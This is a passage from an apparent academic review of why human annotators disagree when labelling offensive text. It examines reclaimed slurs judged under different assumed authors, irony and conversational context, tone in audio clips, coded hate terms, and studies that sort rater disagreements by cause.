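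People can also lie about who they are. If moderators are more lenient towards members of a group, anyone who wants to insult that group has a reason to claim membership. This doesn't affect an experiment in which researchers assign the identity, but it is a serious weakness in a moderation rule, especially one that uses the claimed identity to judge the writer's intention. A false claim may still help to predict how other readers will react, because they see it too. Evidence of a relationship is harder to fake at short notice, since two accounts that have exchanged friendly messages for a year are probably not strangers, even if their profiles are false.

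Researchers who guess identity from dialect also risk telling raters something false. The software that Sap and colleagues used scores how closely a tweet's vocabulary matches African American English. Among Twitter users who had reported their race in a survey, that score correlated at only 0.21 with being African American. Many African Americans don't write in the dialect all the time, which lowers the correlation, so the low figure doesn't mean that most of the notes were wrong. But the researchers couldn't tell which notes were wrong, and raters could only guess when to tick the box.

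A note could explain a tweet's language without making claims about the writer. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, the dialect note lowered answers to the "anyone" question as much as the race note did. But the instructions encouraged raters to treat dialect as a clue to race, so the experiment didn't test linguistic information alone. For the tweet about seeing "his ass", researchers could explain that the phrase means "him" without mentioning the writer's race.

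That wouldn't help where the speaker's group does affect how people take a remark, as with the compliment about good English. Even then, a broad label may describe the speaker poorly. Zhou and colleagues warn that identities with no social role attached, such as "a white person", encourage essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share inherent qualities and experiences. A description such as "a teacher speaking to a student in an English class" gives raters more information and relies less on their beliefs about a race.

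## Reclaimed slurs when the author's group is stated

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the group it targets use without contempt, often for solidarity or pride. Knowing the writer's group should settle how to label a text more often here than elsewhere, because the same sentence may be affectionate from a gay man and hateful from somebody who despises gay people. In two studies, raters judged sentences containing slurs for both an in-group author, who belongs to the group the slur targets, and an out-group author, who doesn't. Many labels depended on the author's group. Agreement among raters was fairly high in the 2024 study and not far above chance in the 2026 study. Neither study put the same question to raters who knew nothing about the author, so neither can show whether knowing the author's group made raters agree more.

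### Two accounts of reclamation

*Pride and Prejudiced* (Jeshion, 2020) distinguishes two main kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, members of a group openly use the word to express pride in belonging to the group, and offer the word to everybody as a fitting name for them. The usual example is "queer". *Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) describes how activists at New York's 1990 Gay Pride Parade handed out a flyer called "Queers Read This", which urged readers to unite under what had been the most harmful slur for gay and trans people. Outsiders now use the word too, mostly as a general term for people who are not heterosexual or not cisgender.

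In insular reclamation, members use the word among themselves to express camaraderie in the face of oppression, but they don't offer it to outsiders to use. The n-word is the usual example. Jeshion argues that only the targeted group can start insular or pride reclamation, and that outsiders eventually use pride-reclaimed words but not insular ones.

Reclaiming a slur takes a long time, and meanwhile the word has both its old meaning and its new one. Two raters who learned the word at different stages may disagree about what it means even if they know who used it.

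In 2014, the philosopher Claudia Bianchi proposed a different account, which Jusińska compares with Jeshion's. Bianchi treats reclaimed uses as a kind of irony, in which the speaker echoes what a bigot would say to reject it. In her example, two gay friends, Al and Bob, are talking about a new colleague, and Al says, "I'm sure Tom is a f*ggot." Al does think Tom is gay, but he is mocking the idea that gay people deserve contempt. Bob can tell because he knows Al, but someone who overhears the remark can't.

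Jusińska thinks the two accounts are compatible. Irony starts the change, and after enough repetition the word has a new meaning that no longer depends on irony.

One reason the speaker's group membership matters to a rater is that, on Bianchi's account, it is evidence of the speaker's attitude. A gay man is unlikely to be endorsing contempt for gay people, so interpretive disagreement should fall when raters learn that the speaker is gay. It won't disappear, because a gay man can still use a slur to hurt another gay man.

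With insular reclamation, group membership also gives a speaker permission to use the word. An outsider who uses the n-word as a friendly greeting breaks this rule, however kindly they mean it. Bianchi (2024) writes in *Call me by my name* that reclaimed uses help set a group's boundaries, which may explain why the word is unwelcome even from a well-meaning outsider. Raters who know the speaker's group will agree on such a case only if they also accept the rule. Someone who thinks nobody should use the word will object to its use by group members too, which is a disagreement about norms.

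### The label that raters dispute most

*Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage* (Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths, 2020) includes a label whose definition depends on the writer's group. The researchers collected about 40,000 Reddit comments that contained a slur for gay, Black or transgender people, and divided them into four categories with twelve subcategories. Derogatory uses convey contempt. In appropriative uses, the targeted group gives the word a purpose of its own. The third category covers other non-derogatory uses, such as quoting, discussing or objecting to a slur, or remembering being called one. The fourth covers homonyms, such as a slur for transgender people that is also short for a car's transmission.

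Twenty trained raters worked in pairs, which the researchers chose to differ as much as possible in sexuality, ethnicity and gender. The pairs agreed on 78.6% of comments (kappa 0.60), and the researchers settled the rest. Only 553 comments were finally labelled appropriative, and the original raters had disagreed about 68% of those, compared with 9% of the derogatory ones. Rarity is probably only part of the reason. Rare labels tend to have high rates of disagreement, but homonyms were also uncommon, at 1,998 comments, and raters disagreed about only 32% of them. Readers can usually tell from the sentence alone that a word refers to a car part, but a comment may not reveal that its writer is transgender.

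The researchers then relabelled 100 comments that raters had labelled derogatory, all from a forum where transgender people parody discussions of transgender topics. They had full access to the thread and the user's history, and 44 of their labels differed from the originals. In one comment, a transgender poster threw a mock tantrum about being "stuck" in a reality they named with the slur.

The label shift is striking, but it comes from a forum full of satire, where context should matter unusually often. Since every comment started with a derogatory label, any error or change of mind could only make the new labels milder. The researchers who relabelled the comments had designed the categories, and nobody repeated the task without the history for comparison. The researchers also saw the thread and the history together, so the 44 changes can't be attributed to the writer's identity alone.

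### The same sentences with two kinds of author

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, told raters which group to assume each post's author belonged to. They use "gender-queer" as an umbrella term for people whose gender falls outside social norms, including transgender and non-binary people. They searched tweets from accounts that listed non-binary pronouns for posts that used a slur, apparently without contempt, but that the toxicity classifier Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. They replaced each slur with a blank to make 109 templates, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another [slur] coworker". They then filled each blank with eight different words in turn, including "queer" and several slurs for transgender people, to make the dataset QueerReclaimLex.

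Six gender-queer raters labelled the posts, with two raters for each combination of template and slur. They judged each post as "harmful", "not harmful" or "uncertain", first supposing that its author belonged to the group the slur names and then supposing that the author didn't. 15.5% of posts counted as harmful with an in-group author, compared with 82.4% with an out-group author.

Raters gave the same answer 83% of the time for in-group authors and 69.5% of the time for out-group authors. The two harm rates are almost mirror images, so this gap isn't simply a result of one label being rarer in one condition. The kappas, 0.80 and 0.60, are too high for these percentages. If the raters use three labels with similar frequencies, chance agreement is at least a third, so an ordinary kappa could not exceed 0.75 for in-group authors or 0.54 for out-group authors. Dorn and colleagues may have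 given partial credit when one rater chose "uncertain". They also removed 88 items that one rater labeled "harmful" and the other "not harmful". If they did this before calculating agreement, all the agreement figures are too high.

The instructions explain part of the label shift and may explain much of the agreement. Nine of the eleven criteria in the definition of harm, including using a slur pejoratively and stereotyping a minority, apply only to out-group authors. A post by an in-group author is harmful only if it makes someone reasonably fear injury or defends an oppressive system such as sexism. A rater who followed this definition closely would have little to decide about most in-group posts. The researchers gave raters a standard for judging posts as well as the author's group, as Sap and colleagues did with their notes about dialect and race.

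Raters didn't treat group membership as complete permission to use a slur, though. They were more likely to see harm in an in-group post if it applied the slur to another person or a group. For out-group authors, they were more lenient when the post quoted a slur, recalled hearing it, objected to it or discussed it. They were also less sure in these cases, choosing "uncertain" 221 times for out-group authors and 82 times for in-group ones. An outsider who repeats a slur to condemn it may be blameless, but a short post doesn't always make that purpose clear.

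Some of the out-group versions are also hard to imagine. In one template, the writer says that not all members of the group can code and that "some of us are actually really dumb". The word "us" places the writer in the group, so a rater who has to assume an outsider wrote it must suppose that the person is lying, joking or quoting somebody. Two raters could easily choose different explanations. For 464 items, more than half of the dataset, both raters thought the text implied an in-group author. Some of the measured disagreement may therefore come from the instruction to imagine an outsider.

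The ratings fit only part of Jeshion's theory. If outsiders may use pride-reclaimed words, raters should have been much more tolerant of an outsider's "queer" than of the other seven words. But the choice of word explained no more than 5% of the variation in the labels. If that limit holds for out-group authors alone and raters treated the other seven words alike, they must have called roughly 60% or more of outsiders' "queer" sentences harmful. Perhaps they did so because the task treated all eight words as slurs. Templates also test this idea poorly, because a sentence that suits one word may sound hostile or odd with another.

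### Three hundred posts and three slurs

Raters had much more freedom in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, a study that Chance, Pattichis and colleagues published in April 2026. The researchers gathered about 12,000 posts from Twitter and existing datasets and selected 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word ("b*tch") and the f-word, which here means the slur for gay men. They chose a mix of posts that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic and posts it had scored as not toxic.

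Each of the 21 raters belonged to a community that has reclaimed the slur they labelled. The researchers recruited them through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people in AI research, and gave them no training. Six people labelled the n-word posts. The paper is inconsistent about how many labelled the other two slurs, but its counts of unanswered questions fit six raters for the f-word and nine for the b-word.

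For each post, raters first assumed that the author belonged to the group and said whether the slur was an example of pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither. They then said whether the use was derogatory, without assuming anything about the author. They also identified the target of the slur and the kind of context, such as a quotation or sarcasm. Finally, they said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, once for an in-group author and once for an out-group author.

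| Krippendorff's alpha | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which kind of reclamation, if any? (in-group author) | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is the use derogatory? (author unstated) | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Report as hate speech? (in-group author) | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report as hate speech? (out-group author) | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

These alphas are all low. Chance and colleagues summarise the last two rows as showing slightly higher agreement on reporting for in-group authors, averaging 0.18 against 0.15. The in-group average is higher only because of the n-word. For the other two slurs, raters agreed more about out-group authors, the reverse of what Dorn and colleagues found.

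Stating the author's group changed the answers, especially for the n-word. The main evidence comes from a comparison with Perspective API, which gives each post a single score for how likely it is to be an identity attack. For n-word posts, the share of raters who would report the post differed from this score by 0.42 on average with an in-group author and by 0.14 with an out-group author. Since the score was the same in both cases, changing the author's stated group must have changed the decisions of at least 28% of raters on average. By the same calculation, the change was at least four percentage points for the b-word and at least one for the f-word.

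Alpha for the n-word is negative, but raters may still have agreed about most posts. Suppose five of the six raters would report every n-word post by an out-group author, and the sixth would report none. Two-thirds of all pairs of raters would then agree on each post, and every rater would be applying a consistent rule, yet alpha would be −0.20. This is because alpha measures whether raters single out the same posts, and in this example no rater distinguishes between posts. Both people interviewed about the n-word thought that only in-group members should use it, so some raters may well have applied a blanket rule. A table of each rater's "yes" answers would show whether they did.

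Raters had particular trouble with the question about reclamation. They all gave the same answer for only 3% to 7% of posts, and that answer was almost always "neither" and never pride or insular reclamation. Several said they couldn't imagine the word being reclaimed in the post they were reading, or couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Jeshion's distinction describes how a whole community treats a word over years, so it may not work for classifying single posts.

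The researchers also looked for features that made raters answer the two reporting questions differently. Raters were more likely to change their answer if they saw pride reclamation in the post, and seldom changed it if they had already called the use derogatory. This suggests that many raters don't think belonging to the group excuses a hostile use, but none of these patterns was statistically significant.

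### Why stating the group left agreement low

Chance and colleagues never asked whether a post should be reported without stating the author's group. Their question about derogatory use did leave the group unstated, and for each slur it had a higher alpha than either reporting question. But a person may find a post derogatory and still not want a machine to report it, so the higher alpha could come from asking about derogatory use instead of reporting. A separate group of raters could have answered the reporting question with no information about the author, which would have allowed a direct comparison. In both studies, the same raters answered for both kinds of author, so they could tell that the author's group was supposed to matter.

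In a group of six raters, each person takes part in five of the fifteen possible pairs, so one rater who misunderstands a question affects a third of the pairs. Chance and colleagues did not train the raters because they expected people in AI research to understand the importance of careful labelling. They conclude that the disagreements are a real feature of how communities interpret slurs and not "incidental noise or annotator error". The interviews make that plausible, but no rater labelled the same post twice, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement was carelessness or indecision.

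Raters also left 11.7% of answers about b-word posts blank, compared with 0.6% for n-word posts. One rater said they felt uncomfortable judging posts that contained slurs for other groups. Of the 300 posts, 25 contained more than one of the three slurs.

Raters lacked most of the facts they would need to recognise irony or friendship. They didn't see the thread or know whom the writer was addressing or what the writer meant. One post says that "b*tches want a lemonade moment so bad". One rater took this as a reference to Beyoncé, whose 2016 album is called *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense, and they gave opposite labels for the context. Knowing that the writer was a woman wouldn't have helped. Other posts were about a real dog, or about cigarettes, which British speakers call by a short form of the f-word.

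The term "in-group" can be ambiguous. A transgender interviewee had not reclaimed the f-word because they saw it as belonging more to gay men who are not transgender, so for them it was out-group language. Another rater might count every LGBTQ+ person as an in-group author. If both are told to assume an in-group author, they will picture different people. Dorn and colleagues defined the group more narrowly, as the people named by the slur's neutral equivalent, but their raters didn't all belong to each of those groups. All four raters who gave details identified with "queer", but only one identified with the most common slur for transgender people.

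Finally, raters who agree on the facts may have different histories with the word. The people interviewed about the b-word had grown up hearing it as an insult to women and met friendlier uses later, at college or online. They also thought older speakers mostly use it as an insult and younger ones more often reclaim it. One interviewee from Nigeria had been more familiar with the f-word as a slur in childhood than with the n-word. One of the three people interviewed about the f-word said that "different people are just going to have a different emotional response". These differences could produce normative disagreement within a group, but a comparison between in-group and out-group raters, like the one in ModelCitizens, would hide them by averaging the ratings within each group.

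Differences in instructions probably explain much of the gap between the two studies' agreement figures. Dorn and colleagues asked raters to apply a detailed definition that distinguished between the two kinds of author. Chance and colleagues asked raters what they would want a moderation system to do, which invites personal opinions about moderation as well as slurs. One interviewee distrusted automated moderation after losing a Facebook Marketplace account, apparently for having the word "trans" in their profile. Someone with that experience might recognise a post as hateful and still not want software to report it. The studies also used different slurs, posts and measures of agreement, so the comparison can't show how much the instructions contributed.

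### Profiles and captions as evidence of membership

Some writers describe themselves in their profiles, which can reveal their group even though real posts don't label it. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta et al., 2026) reports on a competition in which 19 teams built software to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in Italian, Spanish and English. In one task the software received only the post, and in the other it could also use the author's biography, which MultiPRIDE supplied for Italian and Spanish when one was available. Comparing the two tasks shows whether a biography helps software predict the labels, but not whether it makes people agree on them.

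Writers can also explain themselves in the post, but moderators may still reach different decisions. One such case is *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews moderation decisions by Meta, the owner of Instagram. In November 2021, an Instagram account that described itself as a space for discussing queer narratives in Arabic culture posted pictures of Arabic words that people use to insult men they consider effeminate. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures of Derogatory Words in Arabic*, the user wrote in the caption that they had been abused with one of these words and wanted to reclaim the power of such terms.

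Meta removed the post as hate speech. The Board overturned that decision in June 2022 because Meta's policy made an exception for posts that condemn or discuss other people's use of slurs, or that use slurs in an expressly positive way. The caption stated the writer's purpose, which raters in the two studies did not have. The first reviewers may have looked at the words in the pictures and paid little attention to the caption, so that the context had no effect, as happens when raters skip the parent comment. Or they may have known the facts but read the exception more narrowly than the Board did.

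The exception also allows outsiders to post the words to condemn them. Similarly, Dorn and colleagues' raters were more lenient towards outsiders who quoted or objected to a slur. Under the exception, moderators don't have to verify anyone's sexuality, but they still have to judge the post's purpose.

The Oversight Board told Meta to be particularly alert to wrongful removals of this kind, and to consider the effects on marginalised groups as well as the overall accuracy of its enforcement. When the Board consulted organisations that work on free expression and LGBTQIA+ rights, including Arabic speakers, one concern was that it is hard to declare that a slur has been reclaimed for everyone and no longer offends anybody. That would make it hard to draw up a list of permitted words, though such a list would be simpler to enforce.

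## Irony, tone of voice and coded terms

An ironic speaker says one thing and means another, often the opposite. For example, someone might answer a sexist post with "Yes, women should obviously stay in the kitchen" to express contempt for people who talk like that. A rater who misses the irony will probably call the reply offensive. Two raters who both recognize it may still disagree, because one labels the literal words and the other labels what the writer meant.

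Information about the writer would help the rater who missed the joke. It wouldn't settle the disagreement between the two who understood it, since they already agree about what the words express and what the writer thinks. They need guidelines on whether an insult counts as offensive when the writer doesn't mean it. A project could reasonably decide either way. Some readers will take the reply at face value, which is a reason to label it offensive, but removing it would punish someone for mocking sexism.

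In most experiments on irony, raters judge whether a remark is ironic, not whether it is offensive. These experiments therefore measure how well people can work out a writer's attitude, which is only part of labelling offensive text.

### Raters who could ask for the conversation

Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)*, had three undergraduates mark each sentence of 3,020 Reddit comments as ironic or not. The comments came from forums about politics, religion and technology. Raters who couldn't decide from the comment alone could press a button to see the thread or the web page under discussion, but had to record a guess first.

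On average, the raters asked for context on 30% of comments, with individual rates from 12% to 56%. Raters in the experiment by Xenos and colleagues hardly ever chose "unsure". The tasks differ, but people may be more willing to admit that they lack information when they will then receive it. The wide range also suggests that some raters guess where others would look for evidence.

All three raters asked for context on a comment that began "Great idea on the talkathon Cruz" and said he had made Republicans look like "the sane ones". The writer had posted it in a forum for conservatives, which suggested that the praise for Ted Cruz, a conservative senator, was sincere. But the writer's earlier comments repeatedly disparaged Cruz, and all three raters decided that the praise was ironic. Someone who knew only the forum could easily have become more confident in the wrong answer.

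Wallace and colleagues published a chart of each rater's judgments before and after seeing context. The percentages below come from its counts.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on which the rater asked for context | 354 | 822 | 772 |
| "Ironic" before seeing context | 42% | 29% | 50% |
| "Ironic" after seeing context | 27% | 25% | 26% |
| Judgments that changed | 33% | 17% | 30% |

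The chart covers 1,948 requests for context. It may leave some out, because an average request rate of 30% implies about 2,700 if all three raters read every comment. In the cases shown, raters changed a quarter of their judgments after seeing context. They withdrew about half of their "ironic" guesses and added the label to 9% of the other comments, so they judged far fewer comments ironic with context than without it.

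Before seeing context, the three raters differed widely in how often they guessed "ironic", but afterwards they used the label at almost the same rate. We would expect this if they were now relying on the same facts instead of their own guessing habits. The similar rates are only indirect evidence of agreement, though, because each rater asked for context on a different set of comments, and two people can both call 26% of comments ironic without picking the same ones. Wallace and colleagues don't compare agreement before and after context.

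Across all sentences, raters agreed 84.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.341. A rough calculation from those two figures suggests that when one rater called a sentence ironic, another agreed only about 43% of the time. Raters may have disagreed partly because one could have read the thread while another had not asked for it, and partly because the researchers deliberately gave little guidance on what counts as ironic.

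The odds that at least one rater would ask for context were about 4.5 times higher for comments in which someone eventually marked an ironic sentence. A word-counting classifier, typical of 2014, also made more mistakes on comments for which raters had requested context. Its best clues to irony included exclamation marks, "yeah" and "shocked", which people also use sincerely.

### Disagreement about irony when the earlier message is visible

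In two later projects, every rater saw the earlier message. *EPIC* (Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) contains 3,000 posts from Twitter and Reddit, each with one reply. The texts came from Australia, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States, and so did the 74 crowdworkers who judged whether each reply was ironic. Most replies received five judgments.

Raters still disagreed a great deal after reading the earlier message. At least one rater dissented on 2,010 of the 3,000 replies (67%). A group of five would be split that often even if only one person in five took the minority view of each reply. Of the 2,784 replies with enough votes for a closer division, 868 (31%) had at least two votes on each side. If every reply had five votes, these figures would mean that two raters judging the same reply differed about a third of the time. Raters who voted at random, but chose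 "ironic" as often as the actual raters did, would have differed about 43% of the time.

Frenda and colleagues also measured how well each rater agreed with the majority vote. The average kappa was 0.493 for White raters and 0.414 for Asian raters (p = 0.026), while men and women had almost the same average. Raters from India averaged 0.413 and raters from Ireland 0.500, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). The comparison by ethnicity favored White raters because 47 of the 74 raters were White and 18 were Asian, which made the majority vote more likely to reflect White raters' views. The p-value of 0.026 is also modest evidence because the researchers compared raters on six traits.

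Disagreement also varied by subject. Pairs of raters disagreed about 38% of the time on replies about labour, 36% on politics and 29% on the arts. These percentages are calculated from the researchers' figures, again assuming five votes per reply. A language model sorted the replies by topic, so the categories are approximate. Sarcasm about politics may be harder to recognise because the reader needs to know which side the writer is on, as with the comment about Cruz.

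*MultiPICo* (Casola, Frenda and colleagues, 2024) extended the project to nine languages, with 18,778 pairs of posts and replies and 506 raters. Its English part is essentially *EPIC* again, with 74 raters and one label fewer, so it isn't a second test of the English results.

The researchers used a polarisation index, which is high when people within each group agree but the groups contradict each other. Compared with random groups of the same sizes, sorting raters by generation raised the index by more than 10% in seven of the nine languages, and so did sorting them by student status. Students are usually young, so both results may reflect the same difference.

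These increases are small in absolute terms. For English, the index was 0.25 when raters were grouped by generation and 0.21 when they were grouped at random. Most of the apparent conflict between generations would therefore also appear between random groups of the same size. A researcher who knew every rater's age still could not predict most of the disagreements.

Local knowledge may matter for some texts. When raters from India found irony, the index was 0.50 for replies from India and between 0.35 and 0.39 for replies from the other countries. These raters may have recognised jokes that others missed. However, only 15 raters from India took part, and a typical reply had about one vote from each country, so a few people's habits could have produced the gap. The 15 are also an unusual sample of Indian readers, because the crowdsourcing platform had no available raters living in India.

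The disagreement over one of Casola and colleagues' examples is hard to explain by missing facts. Someone had cursed Zeus for making them mortal, and the reply was a drawn-out "Damn you Zeus!" followed by "Every morning." Two women voted "not ironic" and two men voted "ironic". Probably none of the four thought the writer was sincerely angry with Zeus. They may have used "ironic" differently, some for any joke and others only for saying the opposite of what one means. If so, they would need a definition of irony, rather than more of the conversation, to agree.

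Neither project had raters who saw the replies alone, so the results can't show whether the earlier message reduced disagreement. They show only how much raters disagreed when they saw one earlier message but not the writer's other posts, the kind of evidence that exposed the irony about Cruz.

### What a voice adds

Speakers often signal irony by changing their pitch or emphasis, so hearing a remark might settle disagreements that a transcript leaves open. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues labelled 1,954 English and Spanish audio clips for toxicity, each two to eight seconds long. Three members of the research team listened to the clips in each language and chose "yes", "no" or "cannot say". The labelling form hid the transcript until they had answered every other question, so they based their first labels on the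 audio alone.

The three raters heard the speaker's tone, worked from a shared definition of toxicity and met often to discuss difficult cases, but all three gave the same first label to only 66% of clips. Two agreed against one on 32%, and all three chose different labels on the remaining 2%. On average, two raters differed on about 23% of clips.

The next step removed most of this disagreement without any discussion of individual clips. Each rater privately reviewed the majority labels and flagged any that seemed wrong. The team flagged only 7% of all clips, including those with no majority, so about four-fifths of the disputed clips kept the majority label. The dissenting raters may have noticed a slip, changed their minds or decided the point wasn't worth arguing. These possibilities suggest different causes of disagreement, but the final labels are the same in each case.

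The raters then discussed the flagged clips as a group. They failed to reach consensus on eight clips and agreed on "cannot say" for 40, meaning that everyone thought those clips could not be judged without more information.

The raters heard the tone before they gave their first labels, so the rise in agreement came from review and discussion. Tone may also have helped during the discussions, since Bell and colleagues report that many ambiguous clips became clearer when the group listened to the audio again. To measure its effect, researchers would have to give some raters a transcript and others the recording, then compare how well each group agreed before any discussion. They would need to correct the automatic transcripts first, because 21% contained errors.

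Tone of voice did not resolve every clip. One speaker said, "We are gonna have a talk, you and me", and added "You f***ers". Even after hearing the clip, the raters couldn't tell whether this was a joke, and chose "cannot say". They also chose "cannot say" for a clip in which somebody described a man with the n-word, because it could have been either an insult or a reclaimed use. The researchers had told raters not to infer anything about a speaker's identity, so they couldn't use the voice as evidence of it.

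Raters also struggled to tell speakers' own views from words they were quoting or reading aloud. Many clips came from sermons or Bible readings, and the raters labelled one recognisable passage about killing "wicked people" as toxic. A few more seconds of audio might have revealed who was speaking and why, which would probably have helped more than a clearer impression of the speaker's tone. Bell and colleagues think the short clips probably inflated the number of "cannot say" labels.

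The team's 2024 classifier tests don't isolate the effect of tone either. Neither a classifier that used both sound and a transcript nor Detoxify, which used only the transcript, flagged any of the clips labelled "cannot say" or "no consensus" as toxic.

### Words that some raters don't know

A rater can read the whole conversation and still miss an insult if it uses a coded term, a word or symbol whose hateful meaning only some readers recognise. For example, neo-Nazis use "88" to mean "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. A reader who doesn't know this may mistake the 88 at the end of a username for a year of birth. Earlier messages will help that reader only if one of them explains the term.

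In a 2024 experiment, researchers added background explanations of hate terms to the texts that raters were judging. One group of raters belonged to the communities that the hate speech targeted, and the other did not. The researchers expected the first group to know the terms better. Agreement between the two groups rose by up to 11.3% on average after the explanations were added, with the second group's labels moving towards those of the first.

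This pattern fits the idea that the outsiders lacked knowledge. If the two groups had differed only in how much hostility they would tolerate, a definition should have made little difference. The size of the effect is harder to judge. A relative increase of 11.3% would raise an agreement score of 0.50 to about 0.56 and leave most of the disagreement in place. The figure is also the best average result, so other comparisons produced smaller gains.

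Explanations can also influence raters by hinting at the expected label, much as the advice about harmless words did in the experiment by Sap and colleagues. If a note identifies a word as hate terminology, some raters might mark every use of it as hateful, including quotations and reclaimed uses, which would raise agreement but lower accuracy. Researchers could check for this by adding the same notes to harmless texts that contain the terms. Raters who had learned only what the words mean should still judge those texts harmless.

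A dictionary definition may also leave out part of what makes a word hurtful. Hoeken, Zarriess and Alacam (2024) collected about 4,000 examples of possibly hateful words in context, each labeled by three raters. They distinguish a word's descriptive meaning, which a dictionary can give, from connotations that depend on the context and the reader. Two people who have read the same definition can still disagree about those connotations, especially if only one of them has had the word shouted at them.

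Gaps in raters' vocabulary may affect a fairly small share of ordinary texts. In another project, researchers checked about 19,000 labelled texts against a database of terms linked to gender and sexual orientation. In 3% of the texts, they found terms for frequently attacked groups that the raters had not correctly identified. This count leaves out coded terms about race and religion, and the database may lack new slang. Still, explaining the vocabulary seems more likely to help with a limited set of messages than to reduce disagreement much across a whole dataset.

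### When everyone knows it is irony

Recognising irony can make a remark look worse, as with "Great argument!" on Wikipedia, or better, as with the reply about women and the kitchen. It therefore changes the meaning raters judge but doesn't determine which label they should choose.

Raters who know the writer's real attitude can still disagree about whether the irony is acceptable, because they hold different standards. In the tweet about the Penn State abuse case, the writer pretended to despise the victims to mock a trustee. One rater may sympathise with that aim but object to using abused children in a joke, while another may think the trustee's remarks deserved this response.

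Intention matters more to some raters than to others. One rater might excuse any insult that the writer didn't mean, while another might consider how it would feel to come across the words unprepared. People can also use irony so that they can deny an insult they do mean. Raters who worry about this may refuse to excuse ironic insults, even when they accept that the writer was joking.

Researchers could measure how often this happens by asking separate questions about irony, the writer's attitude and offence, much as in Chalmers's method of elimination. Wallace and colleagues' three raters all recognised the irony about Cruz, but a supporter of the senator might have answered differently from a critic if the task had also asked about offence.

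## Studies that sort disagreements by cause

Another way to find out how much disagreement comes from missing facts is to take items on which raters split and work out why. In the largest such study described here, a linguist attributed about two-thirds of the splits over offensive tweets to raters' subjectivity and 14% to missing information. These shares are uncertain because nobody asked the raters why they chose their labels, and many of the splits had more than one plausible cause.

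### Two and a half thousand disputed tweets

For *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues collected 10,753 English tweets from 2020 about COVID-19, the US presidential election and the Black Lives Matter movement. Five American crowdworkers labelled each tweet as offensive or not. All five agreed on 42%, four agreed on 29%, and they split 3–2 on the rest.

Disagreements are common in this collection partly because the researchers looked for them. They first ran five classifiers on 400,000 tweets. All five agreed on about 92% of the tweets, but the researchers took only a third of their sample from that group and the rest from tweets on which the classifiers disagreed.

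Leonardelli and colleagues read through the tweets that split raters 3–2 and noticed many for which raters would have needed more context to tell whether the writer meant to offend anyone. One was "Should a thrown this clowns bike off the bridge!" A reader can't tell who the clown is, or whether the writer is angry with a stranger or teasing a friend. The researchers also noticed anger with no particular target, such as "Enough of this crap!", and many rhetorical questions. They didn't count how often each occurred.

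Two years later, some of the same researchers sorted 2,574 of the split tweets into four classes by cause, in *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023). A trained linguist read each tweet and chose the most likely cause of the split, adding others if several seemed to apply. The table counts only the first cause chosen.

| Class | What it covers | 3–2 splits | 4–1 splits | All |
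|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | Divisive topics, swearing, threats | 996 (66%) | 703 (67%) | 66% |
| Ambiguity | Sarcasm, metaphor, wordplay, rhetorical questions, reported speech | 302 (20%) | 201 (19%) | 20% |
| Missing information | Unexplained pronouns, links, fragments of a thread, non-standard language | 218 (14%) | 142 (13%) | 14% |
| Sloppy annotation | Obvious mistakes | 2 (0.1%) | 10 (0.9%) | 0.5% |

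Some tweets fit their class well. In "2nd wave about to be a b*tch", the writer is plainly complaining about the pandemic, so raters probably differed over the swear word. The linguist classed this disagreement as subjectivity. Another tweet asks "anonymous" to "take them out" without explaining who "they" are, and the linguist put it under missing information. The sloppy annotation class includes a harmless tweet about art across the world that a rater had labelled offensive.

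Xu and Jurgens report in their 2026 survey that Sandri and colleagues found subjectivity to be the dominant cause of disagreement. This accurately summarizes the counts, but it doesn't show that two-thirds of the disagreement would remain if raters knew all the facts.

### Guessing why raters disagreed

The linguist worked only from the text and the votes. Sandri and colleagues acknowledge that personal bias is hard to identify when the raters are unknown, but argue that one can infer it when a tweet is about a divisive subject such as politics, COVID-19 or a social movement. The whole collection covers these three subjects, so one could infer personal bias for almost any tweet in it.

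The researchers also suggest that raters who didn't mind attacks on Donald Trump were probably supporters of Joe Biden, and vice versa. They had no record of how the raters voted in elections. They inferred the raters' politics from the labels and then used those politics to explain the labels. Xu and Jurgens make the related criticism that this approach treats a rater's identity as a property of the tweet.

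Some tweets in the subjectivity class may also have lacked a crucial fact. One of the examples reads "U r going to jail." Sandri and colleagues attribute disagreement about such tweets to raters' differing sensitivity to threats. But raters also couldn't see whether the writer was threatening a stranger, gloating over a politician's arrest or joking with a friend who had broken lockdown rules. If they imagined different situations, they disagreed about what the tweet meant, and reading the thread might have settled that.

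The ambiguity class has a similar problem. The researchers note that readers need context to recognise sarcasm in writing, so disagreement about a sarcastic tweet can come from missing information even though the linguist put it in the ambiguity class. Together, the two classes would put interpretive disagreement at about 34%, but only if the linguist was right about every tweet in the subjectivity class.

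The linguist gave about 40% of the tweets labels from several classes of cause, most often combining subjectivity with missing information. If missing information was a secondary cause of disagreement for all of these tweets, it contributed to as many as 54% of the splits instead of 14%. Choosing a main cause may not make sense for these tweets. For instance, raters split over "Shut up, you idiot" both because they guess differently about the context and because they have different standards for what is offensive, but a sorter would have to attribute the whole split to one cause.

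A second linguist independently sorted 200 of the tweets using the same guidelines, and the two reached a kappa of 0.591. If that figure refers to the four main classes and the sample had the same mix of causes as the full set, they agreed on about 79% of the tweets. Even where they agreed, they may have made the same wrong guess about why the raters disagreed.

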